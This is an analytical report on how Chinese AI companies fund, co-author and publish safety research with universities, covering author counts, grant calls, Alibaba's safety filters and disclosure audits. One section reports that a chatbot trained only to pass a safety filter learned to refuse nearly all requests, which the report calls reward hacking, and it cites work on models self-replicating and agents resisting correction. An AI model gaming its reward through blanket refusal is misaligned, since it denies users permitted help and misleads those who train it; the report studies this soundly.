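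Paper counts leave out the work companies do to help write the regulator's standards. This work is safety activity, but not the kind that the hidden-channel claim describes. Companies have a strong reason to help because they have to meet the standards, and the regulator's role suggests that content security is a large part of the work.

Companies can also benefit from the laboratory's research without taking part. When the laboratory tests a Tencent or Moonshot model for deception and publishes the results, the developer gets a free outside assessment. This may be one reason companies publish so little research of this kind, though none has said so.

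The more recent *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists eight contributors, five from Concordia AI and three from Zhipu. Concordia had written its 2025 framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, and here it worked with a company on a similar subject. Zhipu's participation is open. Its staff are named under a company heading, so they would appear in any count that includes the document and uses all affiliations.

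### How classifying the laboratory changes the totals

In the six main papers from Fudan and the laboratory, named company authors appear only on the two about human feedback.

| Paper | Authors listing a company | Company models involved | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, 2023 | 3 of 27 (ByteDance) | Meta's LLaMA | Ordinary alignment |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | 2 of 27 (Hikvision) | GPT-4, as a judge | Ordinary alignment |
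| *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, 2024 | None | Alibaba, Meta | Frontier safety |
| *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, 2025 | None | 32 systems tested | Frontier safety |
| *SafeWork-R1*, 2025 | None named | Alibaba, DeepSeek | Mostly alignment |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 0 of 21 | Six Chinese companies and several Western ones | Frontier safety |

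The last two papers could still raise the "industry" total if a survey classified the laboratory as a developer. There is a reasonable case for this, because *SafeWork-R1* reports on the safety of a model the laboratory itself trained, which is just what critics want from Chinese companies. The laboratory should be counted in a survey of whether the people who build advanced models in China also study their risks, but including it in a survey of private companies would be misleading because the city funds it.

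The invented set of 100 papers can show the size of the effect. Company staff appear on 30 of those papers and lead five. Suppose the laboratory appears on another ten, in line with its share of Concordia's latest count. Suppose also that it leads six of the ten, with 80% of the authors on each, and has 20% of the authors on each of the other four. Those four would be like BeHonest, a test of honesty in language models that has an author from the laboratory, although another group seems to have led it.

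| Counting rule | Industry credit without the laboratory | With the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 30 | 40 |
| Fractional | 9.75 | 15.35 |
| First-author | 5 | 11 |

Reclassifying Shanghai AI Laboratory as industry raises industry's whole count by a third and more than doubles its first-author count. The increase includes no additional work by company employees, though a reader could not tell this from the new totals alone. The gap between the two counts, which usually indicates company staff on other institutions' papers, grows only from 25 to 29. The four additional papers in that gap have authors from the laboratory but none from a company.

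## Internships, joint laboratories, grants and professors' companies

Fudan's first paper about human feedback lists ByteDance in its author lines and the second lists Hikvision, but neither paper's author lines show how the company became involved. An author may have been an intern at the company, or the company may have given the group a grant and lent it an engineer. These arrangements leave different evidence in a paper and give the company different amounts of control over it.

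### Internships and visits

A research intern usually spends several months in a company team, using its computers and sometimes its data. The team therefore normally has to approve the intern's research question, which gives the company more control than it has over research it only funds. But some interns bring a project their university group had already started, and the company may then contribute little more than computing and advice.

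The DeepSeek paper on reward models looks company-directed because its first author was an intern and its last author was a DeepSeek employee. The intern listed DeepSeek before Tsinghua, but that order is weak evidence on its own, since it may only reflect a company rule or the student's preference.

Ant Group has offered internships along with research grants. The China Computer Federation (CCF), the professional society for computer scientists, has run a research fund with Ant since 2020. In the guide for the fund's second year, CCF (2021) told applicants that Ant would offer internships to their students and visits of three to 12 months to the academics. Ant shaped each project before any student arrived, because applicants had to choose one of 51 topics and reviewers considered how well each proposal matched Ant's needs. The resulting paper might list Ant as an affiliation or mention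 only the grant.

Visits by professors are harder to spot. Tencent (2020) described a scheme that pairs each visiting academic with one of its research teams to work on problems that interest both, with access to real products and data. Tencent pays an allowance, and the visit can be as short as one week a month for three months. A professor who spent three weeks there would probably list only the university on a paper, even if the Tencent team had helped choose the problem.

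Recruitment can explain most of these ties. A company can try out a student before making a job offer, and the student gets computing power, a salary and a better CV. Abdalla and colleagues found that such ties are common among Chinese students, so one student's link to a company is weak evidence that the company wanted a particular paper.

### Joint laboratories

In a joint laboratory, a company typically supports a university group for several years, and the group's members may add the laboratory's name to everything they publish. This can make a count too high or too low, as the affiliations of Zhang Ningyu show. Zhang is a computer scientist at Zhejiang University who works on knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between people, places and things.

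*Efficient and Robust Knowledge Graph Construction* (Zhang, Gui and Nan, 2022) lists Zhang's affiliation as "Zhejiang University & AZFT Joint Lab for Knowledge Engine". AZFT is a research institute set up by Alibaba and the university, but a program searching for "Alibaba" would miss this affiliation. Zhang's more recent profile in a database of computer scientists (*Ningyu Zhang*) instead names a joint laboratory with Ant Group, and lists at least 228 papers since 2013. A program that applied the profile's affiliation to every paper would credit Ant even with any that Zhang wrote before working with the company.

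Neither affiliation shows who directed the work. A company that pays for a laboratory probably discusses the laboratory's general direction with the professor, but it may not have asked for any particular paper. Company employees among the authors, or experiments on private company data, would be better evidence that the company helped direct the work.

Ant has also published with Tsinghua, and their most relevant paper covers the security framework for the OpenClaw agent. That paper could have come from a joint laboratory, a grant, or a one-off project that began after the government's warnings about the agent, and Ant's name would appear on it in the same way in each case.

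### What company research funds buy

Tencent's Rhino-Bird fund, which it has run with CCF since 2013, illustrates how company grants work. According to CCF's guide (2023), Tencent offered 28 topics in May 2023, and early-career academics had a month to apply for one of them. Academic and industry reviewers then chose the winners. Tencent planned to support 20 to 30 projects for a year, with RMB 150,000–200,000 (roughly $20,000–30,000) each. The total would be RMB 6 million at most, which is very little for a company of Tencent's size.

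Recipients have to write "Sponsored by CCF-Tencent Open Fund" on their papers. If no Tencent employee is an author, this line may be the only sign of Tencent's involvement. However, CCF signs the contract on Tencent's behalf, so a carelessly compiled database could list CCF as the funder and omit Tencent.

The author, the university and Tencent jointly own the results. This gives Tencent legal rights, but it is weak evidence that the research should count as Tencent's own, because the same clause covers every project, however much anyone at the company cared about it. The guide does not require Tencent to approve papers before publication, but applicants must be able to sign a confidentiality undertaking, and the final contract could add restrictions.

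Zhipu's fund with CCF had similar terms. It offered RMB 100,000–200,000 for a year, along with computing that a third company, Paratera, donated (CCF, 2022). The required acknowledgement named only the CCF–Zhipu fund, so an author could follow the rules without mentioning Paratera.

Zhipu's latest grant call is mainly about getting universities to use its products. Zhipu issued the call, *中国高校产学研创新基金―智谱应用创新专项申请指南说明* (2026), with a research centre of the Ministry of Education. The topics include training specialised versions of Zhipu's GLM models and building "digital employees" to handle university paperwork. Half of each award comes as access to software and hardware platforms.

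| Fund | Value of each project | Who owns the results | Required acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCF–Ant, 2021 | RMB 250,000–400,000 | Negotiated for each project | Yes |
| CCF–Zhipu, 2022 | RMB 100,000–200,000, plus computing | Author, university and Zhipu | Yes |
| CCF–Tencent, 2023 | RMB 150,000–200,000 | Author, university and Tencent | Yes |
| Education Ministry centre–Zhipu, 2026 | RMB 200,000–500,000, half of it as platform access | University and its partner in the fund | None stated |

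Some of these grants buy research, while others are closer to support for a field. Ant's 2021 fund was closer to buying research, since Ant set the topics, judged proposals partly by its own needs and listed prototypes and source code among the possible results. The 2024 fund from the cybersecurity company NSFOCUS, which had a track on AI security, was an even clearer case, since CCF (2024) stated that the fund was meant to strengthen the company's products.

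Baidu's fund seems designed to win users for its PaddlePaddle software and Ernie models. It gave academics under 40 money, data and technical support for research based on them, and CCF (2024) presented their wider use in research as a goal. The 2022 Zhipu fund can most plausibly be called support for the field, because its stated purpose was to let more researchers work on large models when few could afford to, although Zhipu still took a share of the rights.

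A company's control can also increase after the first grant. CCF (2022) explained in an annex on follow-on awards that when a Rhino-Bird project goes well, a Tencent research team and the academic can agree on further work and a budget, and the Tencent team then applies for the money. Because somebody inside Tencent clearly wants the result at that point, a paper from a follow-on project is much better evidence of company interest than one from a first grant, but the two might carry the same acknowledgement.

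Tencent ran a separate scheme for unsuccessful applicants, in which it paid to patent promising ideas from their proposals and gave each winner RMB 50,000. The company and the university shared the patent, and Tencent could use it free of charge, according to CCF (2022). Such a project might produce a patent but no paper.

Universities have good reasons to accept these terms. Few can match a large company's computing power, and CCF (2021) promised Rhino-Bird winners access to graphics processors on Tencent's cloud. The grants also suit young academics, who need money for students and may value the prestige of winning a national competition. Companies get an inexpensive way to meet promising researchers.

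### How often the funds ask for safety research

The topic lists are direct evidence of whether companies use these funds to commission frontier safety research. Zhipu's 2022 fund suggested 15 topics, including robustness, factual accuracy and overconfidence on questions unlike the training data (CCF, 2022). CCF described poor robustness as a potential security threat, but all three topics mainly concern reliability.

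Four more recent lists contain 121 topics. One is an undated Tencent document, *申报主题*, that refers to 2025 as the current year. It does not name the fund, but its format suggests Rhino-Bird. Ant issued two of the others. AntTech's *Explore the 2025 CCF‑Ant Research Fund* (2025) lists the topics in its fund with CCF, and NYU Shanghai's *2026 CAAI-Ant Group Research Fund (AGI Special Program)* (2026) covers a newer fund with the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence.

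| Call | Topics | Closest to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent, 2025 | 39 | Content moderation, identity checks for AI agents, detection of AI-generated material |
| CCF–Ant, 2025 | 50 | Defence against face-swapping, reliability of robots |
| CAAI–Ant, 2026 | 26 | Evaluation of how controllable AI agents are |
| Education Ministry centre–Zhipu, 2026 | 6 | None |

Only the topic on the controllability of agents comes close to frontier safety. It could lead to research on agents that resist correction, but Ant also has an ordinary business reason to want agents that follow instructions, since it handles payments. The fund offers RMB 300,000 per project, and most of its other topics concern products or capabilities, such as advertising agents and planning for coding agents.

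Tencent's topic on content moderation, which is content-security work, is a much clearer case of a company seeking help with its own problem. Tencent wanted a model that would skim a text for its subject, reread it closely for harmful material, compare what it found with the rules and then name the type of harm. Tencent also wanted the model to decide when such careful reasoning was worthwhile.

If Tencent, Ant or Zhipu wanted universities to do frontier safety research for them, these funds would be a cheap and obvious way to ask. Such topics are almost completely absent, which is fairly strong evidence that the companies rarely ask through open calls. Tencent and Zhipu did allow applicants to go beyond the suggested directions, so a professor interested in deception might fit it under a topic on agents, but the idea would come from the professor.

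Ant's fund with CCF shows that a lack of money alone doesn't explain the lack of safety topics. AntTech reports spending more than RMB 50 million on over 150 projects since 2020, or about RMB 330,000 each. Privacy, encryption and secure software make up a large part of the 2025 list, so Ant pays academics for security research when its business needs it.

### Contracts and closed calls

Open calls show only part of company funding. ZTE, a telecoms equipment maker, limits its university fund to partner institutions, and its 2025 guide to the fund forbids recipients from sharing the document with outsiders without written permission (ZTE, 2025). A researcher searching for public calls would therefore normally never see the topics. ZTE is not one of the ten main AI companies, but any of them could have a similar arrangement.

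Service contracts can leave even less trace in published papers. *Research on Security of AI Large Language Models*, a project record from Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University, describes an RMB 100,000 contract that ran from late September to the end of December 2025. The university classified it as a technical service. The record names no partner, so the client could have been a company or a government office. Such work may well end in a private report, with no published paper to list the client as an affiliation or acknowledge its funding.

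A company has far more control over a study it commissions, such as DeepSeek's outside assessment of V4 Pro, than over research funded by a Rhino-Bird grant, because it can specify the question and the model. But commissioning a study is different from co-authoring one, so finding more such contracts would not show that university-led papers contain hidden company work.

Nobody seems to know how much Chinese safety research depends on company money. EconoTimes found no figures on support for independent safety researchers, whom the writer Nick Corvino described as having "basically no money". Companies supplied 77% of the donations to Chinese charitable organisations in 2023, but scientific research received less than 10% of the total, and there is no separate figure for AI safety. Corvino argues that the rules on nonprofits also favour work inside established institutions. A company that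 wanted only to support the field would therefore probably give to a university, and it could be hard to tell the gift from a payment for research without seeing the contract.

### Professors' companies

A professor with a stake in a company may list only the university as an affiliation, as Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie did on SafetyBench. The connection would not appear in the acknowledgements either, unless the company had also paid for the work. It is more likely to appear on the professor's CV or the company's website.

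Zhang Bo, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, is chief scientist at RealAI. The company sells technology for protecting AI systems, and *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that this gives him some incentive to emphasise safety and security. RealAI worked with Tsinghua on the study of altered images that could fool chatbots. Such research helps a security company develop its products and is also good advertising, because it shows customers why they might need protection.

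Zhang's interest probably began with his academic work rather than with RealAI. He helped to establish Tsinghua's AI research group in 1978 and has argued for years that deep learning systems are hard to explain or control. RealAI is not one of the main model developers, so its papers are weak evidence that those developers do safety research through universities.

### State programmes that favour joint teams

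Government funding gives universities and companies another reason to work together. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, a review of 26 models, highlighted the role of collaboration between government, industry and academia in building them. Some research programmes now encourage such partnerships through their funding rules.

The national AI programme's call for proposals, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* (2026), requires at least four yuan of matching funds for every yuan from the state. A team that received RMB 5 million would have to find at least another RMB 20 million. The programme office encourages ties between universities and industry but does not require a company partner or specify where the matching money must come from. Few university groups could raise that much alone, so many will probably look for a company to provide it. If the company contributes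 money but no co-authors, the paper may acknowledge only the state grant.

One of the call's six tasks, on trustworthy AI, is to develop tools that detect and repair errors in AI-assisted science, such as invented references and experiments that nobody could carry out. The tools must catch at least 90% of false citations. Up to three teams will compete. The task also mentions attacks through outside software tools, but it is mainly about reliability.

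The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) has funded content governance through a programme on cyberspace security, which had RMB 228 million for 19 tasks in 2023. Applied projects had to raise at least 1.5 yuan for every yuan from the state, according to MOST's *“网络空间安全治理”重点专项2023年度项目申报指南* (2023). Companies could lead or join these projects. Under MOST's *“网络空间安全治理”重点专项2022年度项目申报指南* (2022), the project leader had in principle to be the person who had the main idea and actually ran the research. If applicants followed that rule, the leader's employer is a good guide to who directed the project.

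Shanghai's grant rules can make a project look more academic than it was. In a call for information-technology research, *关于发布2025年度关键技术研发计划“新一代信息技术”项目申报指南的通知* (2025), the city's science commission offered up to RMB 2 million for a project on basic software for scientific computing. A company had to contribute at least twice the grant only if it led the application, so a company and a university with equal roles could let the university lead to save money, without any intent to conceal safety research.

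Universities can also get public money for alignment without a company. A National Natural Science Foundation call on generative AI, *“生成式人工智能基础研究”专项项目申请指南*, lists safety alignment as one of six research areas, with others such as model design and computing efficiency. However, the foundation looks for industry links in some larger AI projects, including those in *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026), a programme on explainable AI. An applicant might add a company to such a bid because reviewers expect one.

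Shanghai AI Laboratory funds research as well as publishing it. In 2025 it and the city's science commission offered one-year grants of RMB 500,000 for projects on large models (*关于发布2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知*, 2025). Any organisation in Shanghai could apply for the projects on robots that learn by themselves and models that keep improving after training. A Fudan paper that acknowledged such a grant from the laboratory would have received public support, even if someone later classified the laboratory as industry.

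Companies have the most influence where the state lets them set the research questions. The National Natural Science Foundation finances one fund jointly with companies, and the fund's call for proposals, *关于发布2026年度国家自然科学基金企业创新发展联合基金项目指南（第二批）的通告* (2026), lists research topics under the name of the company that wants them. Key projects receive about RMB 2.6 million over four years, 13 times the largest Rhino-Bird grant. Shanghai's Explorer Plan goes further by making companies both "question-setter" and examiner (*关于发布2025年度基础研究计划“探索者计划”（第一批）项目申报指南的通知*, 2025).

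Under the Explorer Plan, a company could choose a safety question and judge the answer, and the resulting paper could name only a university and a city grant. That is very close to what the hidden-channel claim describes. But the projects in these two calls have more to do with heavy industry. The national fund's call includes a China National Petroleum project on making plastics, and Shanghai's call offers RMB 1 million for a language model that helps predict corrosion in nuclear reactors.

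## What companies publish and say under their own names

Funding calls show what companies ask universities to study. The companies' own papers test the hidden-channel claim more directly, because a company that did its safety research through universities would probably use the results and cite the papers. Alibaba's record provides the most evidence. Between September 2025 and January 2026, two of its teams released filters that screen what users and chatbots write, and its security department published a paper with several universities on how chatbots should treat people in distress. This work is easy to find without searching university papers for company names, though hardly any of it is frontier safety research.

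### Two safety filters from Alibaba

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that Alibaba's Qwen team released in three sizes, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. Each size has one variant that checks a complete text and another that checks an answer token by token as the chatbot writes it, so that the filter can interrupt before the user has read much of the answer.

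Qwen3Guard labels texts as safe, unsafe or controversial. Controversial texts are those whose safety depends on context, and developers can choose whether the filter treats them as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

The team trained the filter on 1.19 million examples, but few of these were labelled controversial. To find more, the team split the data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones, so that one was stricter. Each pair then classified the other half, and the team marked an example as controversial when the strict and lenient models gave it different labels.

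Zhao and colleagues compared the filter with seven others using F1, a score out of 100 that rises as a filter catches more harmful texts and falls as it raises more false alarms.

| Test | Best rival | Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| English questions, average of seven tests | 87.0 | 90.0 |
| English answers, average of seven tests | 79.9 | 83.9 |
| Chinese questions on political topics | 48.3 | 88.6 |
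| Chinese answers on political topics | 46.5 | 90.4 |

The English averages slightly overstate Qwen3Guard's performance, because the team used whichever mode did better on each test. The lead on political topics is ten times as large, but the team wrote that test itself, and the rival filters were probably never meant to catch such material. Still, the team built a private test with more than 5,000 political questions and answers, so it clearly needs its filter to do well on them, and the obvious reason is Chinese content rules.

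The other categories include violence, sexual content, self-harm, personal data and copyright. The filter also covers instructions for making weapons and for hacking, so it has some relevance to severe misuse. None of the categories concerns a model that deceives its developers or resists their control.

A separate group, which signs as Alibaba-AAIG, released the second filter. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) gives its verdict in the first token it writes, and the probability of that token serves as a measure of confidence. Developers who need a fast result can stop there, or they can let the model continue and explain its verdict, for example to a moderator reviewing a complaint. They can also add a category or change the scope of an existing one by instruction, without retraining the filter. To train the filter to follow such instructions, the team had another model invent rules for existing examples,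 so that the right label depended on the rules as well as the text.

By default, *YuFeng-XGuard* looks for 28 kinds of harm, from drug crimes and malicious code to unqualified legal advice. Unlike Qwen3Guard, it has no default category for political topics, though it has one for inciting social disruption. It also leaves out the model's own misconduct, as one would expect of a content moderation tool.

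Concordia's count would probably exclude the two filters, which are company safety work, for reasons unrelated to universities. A count by affiliation could also miss Qwen3Guard, because its title page lists only "Qwen Team".

Missing affiliations could also hide a university's part in company research. Zhao and colleagues list 43 contributors, ten of them as core contributors, without saying where any of them work or study. If one was a doctoral student on an internship, the student's university would get no credit.

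The list is also evidence of how many people Chinese companies employ to reduce harm. CMLKevin and Sun guessed five to ten at each of the main companies. That looks too low for Alibaba, since Qwen3Guard alone had ten core contributors and a different Alibaba group built the second filter, though some of the Qwen3Guard contributors probably spent only a few weeks on the project. The guess may be more accurate for a small developer such as StepFun.

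### Training a chatbot with the filter

The Qwen team also did research closer to alignment. Zhao and colleagues used the Qwen3Guard filter to train Qwen3-4B, a small chatbot that can answer directly or reason first. In the first experiment, the chatbot received a reward of 1 if the filter classified both its reasoning and its answer as safe, and 0 otherwise.

The chatbot learned to refuse almost everything. Its refusal rate when answering directly rose from 12.9% to 96.6%, and nearly all its answers were safe because they contained so little. This is a simple case of reward hacking, which DeepSeek has also been trying to reduce.

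In the second experiment, the team added a helpfulness score, h, from another model and changed the reward:

- unsafe reasoning or answer: the lower of −10 and h
- refusal: the lower of −5 and h
- anything else: h

The training now penalized the chatbot for refusing, but less than for giving a harmful answer. The refusal rate fell to 5.3%, lower than before any safety training. WildGuard, an outside filter, rated 98.1% of the answers safe, up from 64.7%.

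A large Qwen model, which was a stricter judge, rated 47.5% of answers safe before the training and 86.5% after, so it still rated about one in seven unsafe. In reasoning mode, the chatbot's score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, fell from 55.9% to 51.2%, and its mathematics score fell by two points. In human-preference-style comparisons on ordinary requests, GPT-4.1 rated it slightly better.

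The token-by-token filter needed training data that showed where the harm in an answer begins, whereas an ordinary label only marks the whole answer as harmful. The team cut off each harmful answer at each token in turn and had several models finish it. If at least 85% of the completed answers were unsafe or controversial, and a second model also classified the text up to that token as unsafe, the team marked the token as where the harm began.

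In about 86% of 813 test answers, the filter's first alarm fell in the same sentence that human annotators had picked. The filter did less well on texts that included a model's reasoning, which tends to be long and untidy. It caught the problem within 128 tokens in about two thirds of those cases.

Zhao and colleagues connected the filter to CARE, a method that makes a chatbot go back and try again when the filter flags its output. As judged by the large Qwen model, this raised the share of safe direct answers from 47.5% to 85.7%, almost as much as the safety training had. Users had to wait for an extra 70 tokens on average.

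Alibaba published all this under its own team's name. The work on resisting manipulative prompts could count as frontier safety under Concordia's broad definition. This suggests that a large Chinese company can do this kind of research without a university when it has a use for the results. That is less certain for research on deception or loss of control, which would not help the company sell a filter or satisfy a regulator.

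### What Alibaba took from university research

Zhao and colleagues on the Qwen team credit one of their main ideas, the "controversial" label, to a 2024 paper by Zhang and others. This is almost certainly the ShieldLM paper, which came from Huang Minlie's group at Tsinghua and had no company authors.

With the label, the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard scored 80.9 and 80.2 in loose mode on two sets of questions with fairly permissive standards, up from 71.1 and 70.2 without it. The gains on most other tests were small, and a few scores fell slightly. Alibaba's Qwen team had also changed how the label was made, using disagreements between models instead of the human-written rules the Tsinghua team relied on.

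A university's idea reached a company's product in less than two years, through published work that any developer could have read. The university also drew on the company's work, because the Tsinghua team had built ShieldLM on an open-weight Qwen model. Neither side needed to ask the other for anything, and the exchange would have worked the same way if they had been in different countries.

Peking University's data are even more useful to Alibaba. The Qwen team used BeaverTails, from Yang Yaodong's group, to test its filter in English and in Chinese translation. It also used questions from the dataset to build a new test of models' reasoning, and answers from it to check whether the filter could identify the right type of harm. Alibaba-AAIG used DeepSeek-V3 to translate BeaverTails into about two dozen languages to train *YuFeng-XGuard*, though neither DeepSeek nor Peking University was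 a partner in that project.

The best candidate for a hidden channel is S-Eval, a set of safety test questions with its own classification of risks. Alibaba-AAIG adopted the classification as its filter's default policy and used the questions as a main source of training data. S-Eval appears to be joint work by Zhejiang University and Alibaba. If so, company staff helped academics write a safety benchmark and the company then built a product on it, which closely matches the hidden-channel claim.

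However, Alibaba-AAIG describes S-Eval as an established, open classification that it chose instead of inventing a proprietary one. A company would describe a public standard this way, so the description doesn't suggest that Alibaba commissioned the benchmark for its own use. A whole count would also credit Alibaba with the S-Eval paper if the database recorded the authors' affiliations correctly. The risks are the same 28 kinds of harmful content, so even if this were a clear case of hidden company work, the work would be on content moderation.

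We expect filters to draw on university research more than most products do, because they need large amounts of harmful text and academics have published a lot of it for free. A company training its main chatbot has many other concerns, so its report might cite far fewer university safety papers. The two filters are good evidence that companies can use such papers in products, but this may happen less often with other products.

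### A joint paper with Alibaba in a leading role

Alibaba also writes safety papers with universities. One of them, *Oyster-I* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), argues that chatbots rely too heavily on refusing. Most safety training assumes that people who ask dangerous questions mean harm, but some of them are in distress. Someone thinking about suicide who gets a flat refusal may ask again, become more desperate or move to a less careful chatbot.

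The paper proposes what the team calls constructive safety alignment, in which the model tries to guide such a user towards a safe and useful outcome. The model has to anticipate how the user will react to each possible reply, which the team treats as a game theory problem because the best reply depends on what the user does next. It also has to judge where acceptable help becomes harmful in the particular case, and keep its reasoning on track.

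Duan and colleagues trained a model in this way and released it with the code and a new benchmark of constructive replies. They reported that it was the safest open model at the time, came close to GPT-5 on that benchmark, and approached the level of OpenAI's o1 on a set of jailbreaks. These comparisons are more than a year old, and a team's results on its own benchmark should be treated with some caution. The research is about treating users well, which a company with a popular chatbot has both commercial and humane reasons to want.

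HyperAI's *Constructive Security Alignment (CSA)*, a short online entry about the method, attributes it to Alibaba's security department, Tsinghua, Fudan and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The Tsinghua professors Su Hang and Zhu Jun are 18th and 19th of the 30 authors. Professors who direct a project are normally listed at the end, so Alibaba probably led this one.

If the affiliations are right, *Oyster-I* is nearly the reverse of the paper in which three ByteDance employees were scattered through a long list of Fudan authors, since here the academics are in the middle of the author list. Alibaba seems to have led the paper, but fractional counting by organisation would understate its part, giving it 25% of the credit and the three universities 75%. Whole counting would give Alibaba a full credit.

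Alibaba put its name on such a paper, which is some evidence against the idea that companies prefer not to draw attention to their safety work. But the topic is uncontroversial, and a company might like to be seen helping people in distress but be much less willing to publish a paper showing that its own model deceives users.

### What the SemiAnalysis audit measured

SemiAnalysis found that Chinese developers published safety results for only 31 of 857 releases. This is better evidence of their disclosure habits than of how much safety work they do. According to China Economic Review, the audit covered all of the ten main companies except Ant Group.

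A release counted only if it had a published safety result that the researchers could match to that particular model. A general promise to test models carefully would not count, nor would a result for a whole family if nobody could tell which version the company had tested. Results were available for 31 releases, and 813 had no safety disclosure. For the other 13, the company had presumably published something about safety but no usable result.

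The number of releases probably makes the companies look worse than they are. The companies average 95 releases each, which suggests that SemiAnalysis counted different sizes and versions of a model separately. Qwen3Guard would count as six releases. A company that tested the largest of six versions and published the result would score one out of six, even if the other five were smaller copies.

But this can't explain most of the shortfall. Even if only one release in ten was a major model, or about 86 in total, and all 31 results were for these, the companies would have published results for only 36% of their major models. The audit also goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published such results, so it is a better measure of the whole period than of current practice.

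Timing is a more serious criticism of the companies. Of the 31 results, 22 came out after launch, when people were already using the model. If the model was open-weight, they could keep using it whatever the tests showed.

Safety results published after a model's release are also easy to overlook. The Qwen team's experiments with its filter include safety scores for the original Qwen3-4B. The large Qwen model judged fewer than half of its answers to a set of mostly harmful prompts to be safe. Alibaba published these figures after releasing the chatbot, in a report on a different product, so someone who checked only the chatbot's own report would miss them. Zhao and colleagues had good reason to include a poor starting score, since it makes the improvement look larger.

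SemiAnalysis could not count private tests. Companies must have run many of these to pass the regulator's review before launch, so we can be most confident that they tested for content security.

Companies can also have their models tested by an official body. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, invited companies to register for safety evaluations in 2026. It planned to run the tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A certificate helps a company sell to cautious customers and show that it takes safety seriously without writing a paper or describing its tests in a model report.

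Disclosure scores don't measure research. A company could get a perfect score by running a few university benchmarks on every model and publishing the results, even if it had never studied a new question. A company that published excellent work on deception could still score zero if it never tested its own releases.

### What people in the industry say

Statements from company employees could reveal more than author lists do, since someone at Alibaba or Tencent would know who proposed a joint project. The observers at Shanghai's 2026 World AI Conference got the impression that leading developers see safety as a matter of compliance. They had met many people in the industry, but conversations at a conference are weaker evidence than a company's research plans would be.

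The people the observers met also had something to gain from appearing responsible. Graylin and colleagues report that several complained about export controls and the US blacklisting of Chinese organisations, and that the goodwill gesture they most often requested was taking organisations off the list. A company that wanted American goodwill would have good reason to mention a research programme with Tsinghua on catastrophic risk. Yet the observers heard mainly about compliance, which is mild evidence that the companies had little such research to mention.

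Research on whether a model can escape control or help with a cyberattack is sensitive, so an employee might not want to discuss it with foreign visitors. That could explain silence about particular results, but it is a less convincing explanation for silence about a partnership, since a company can say that it works with a university without revealing their results.

Chinese developers also need their engineers for other work. They cannot get all the advanced chips they want, and Graylin and colleagues report that adapting models to Chinese-made chips takes a lot of engineering time. This gives companies a strong reason to leave safety research to universities and read the published results. The research would then belong to the universities, and the result would be the pattern seen in Alibaba's filters, where the company's staff used academic ideas and data that they had not needed to help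 create.

Some companies have recently done more safety work themselves. ByteDance's new safety department is a sign that the company wants its own staff to do at least some of it. ByteDance may also do research through universities, but it would have had less need for the department if it already had a productive arrangement with them.

Alibaba's papers come closest to a company's own account of how it uses universities. The Qwen team cites Tsinghua's label and Peking University's data the same way it cites filters from Meta and Google. *Oyster-I* lists the universities as co-authors on a project that Alibaba seems to have run. In both cases, Alibaba does not present a university as the place where it does its safety research.
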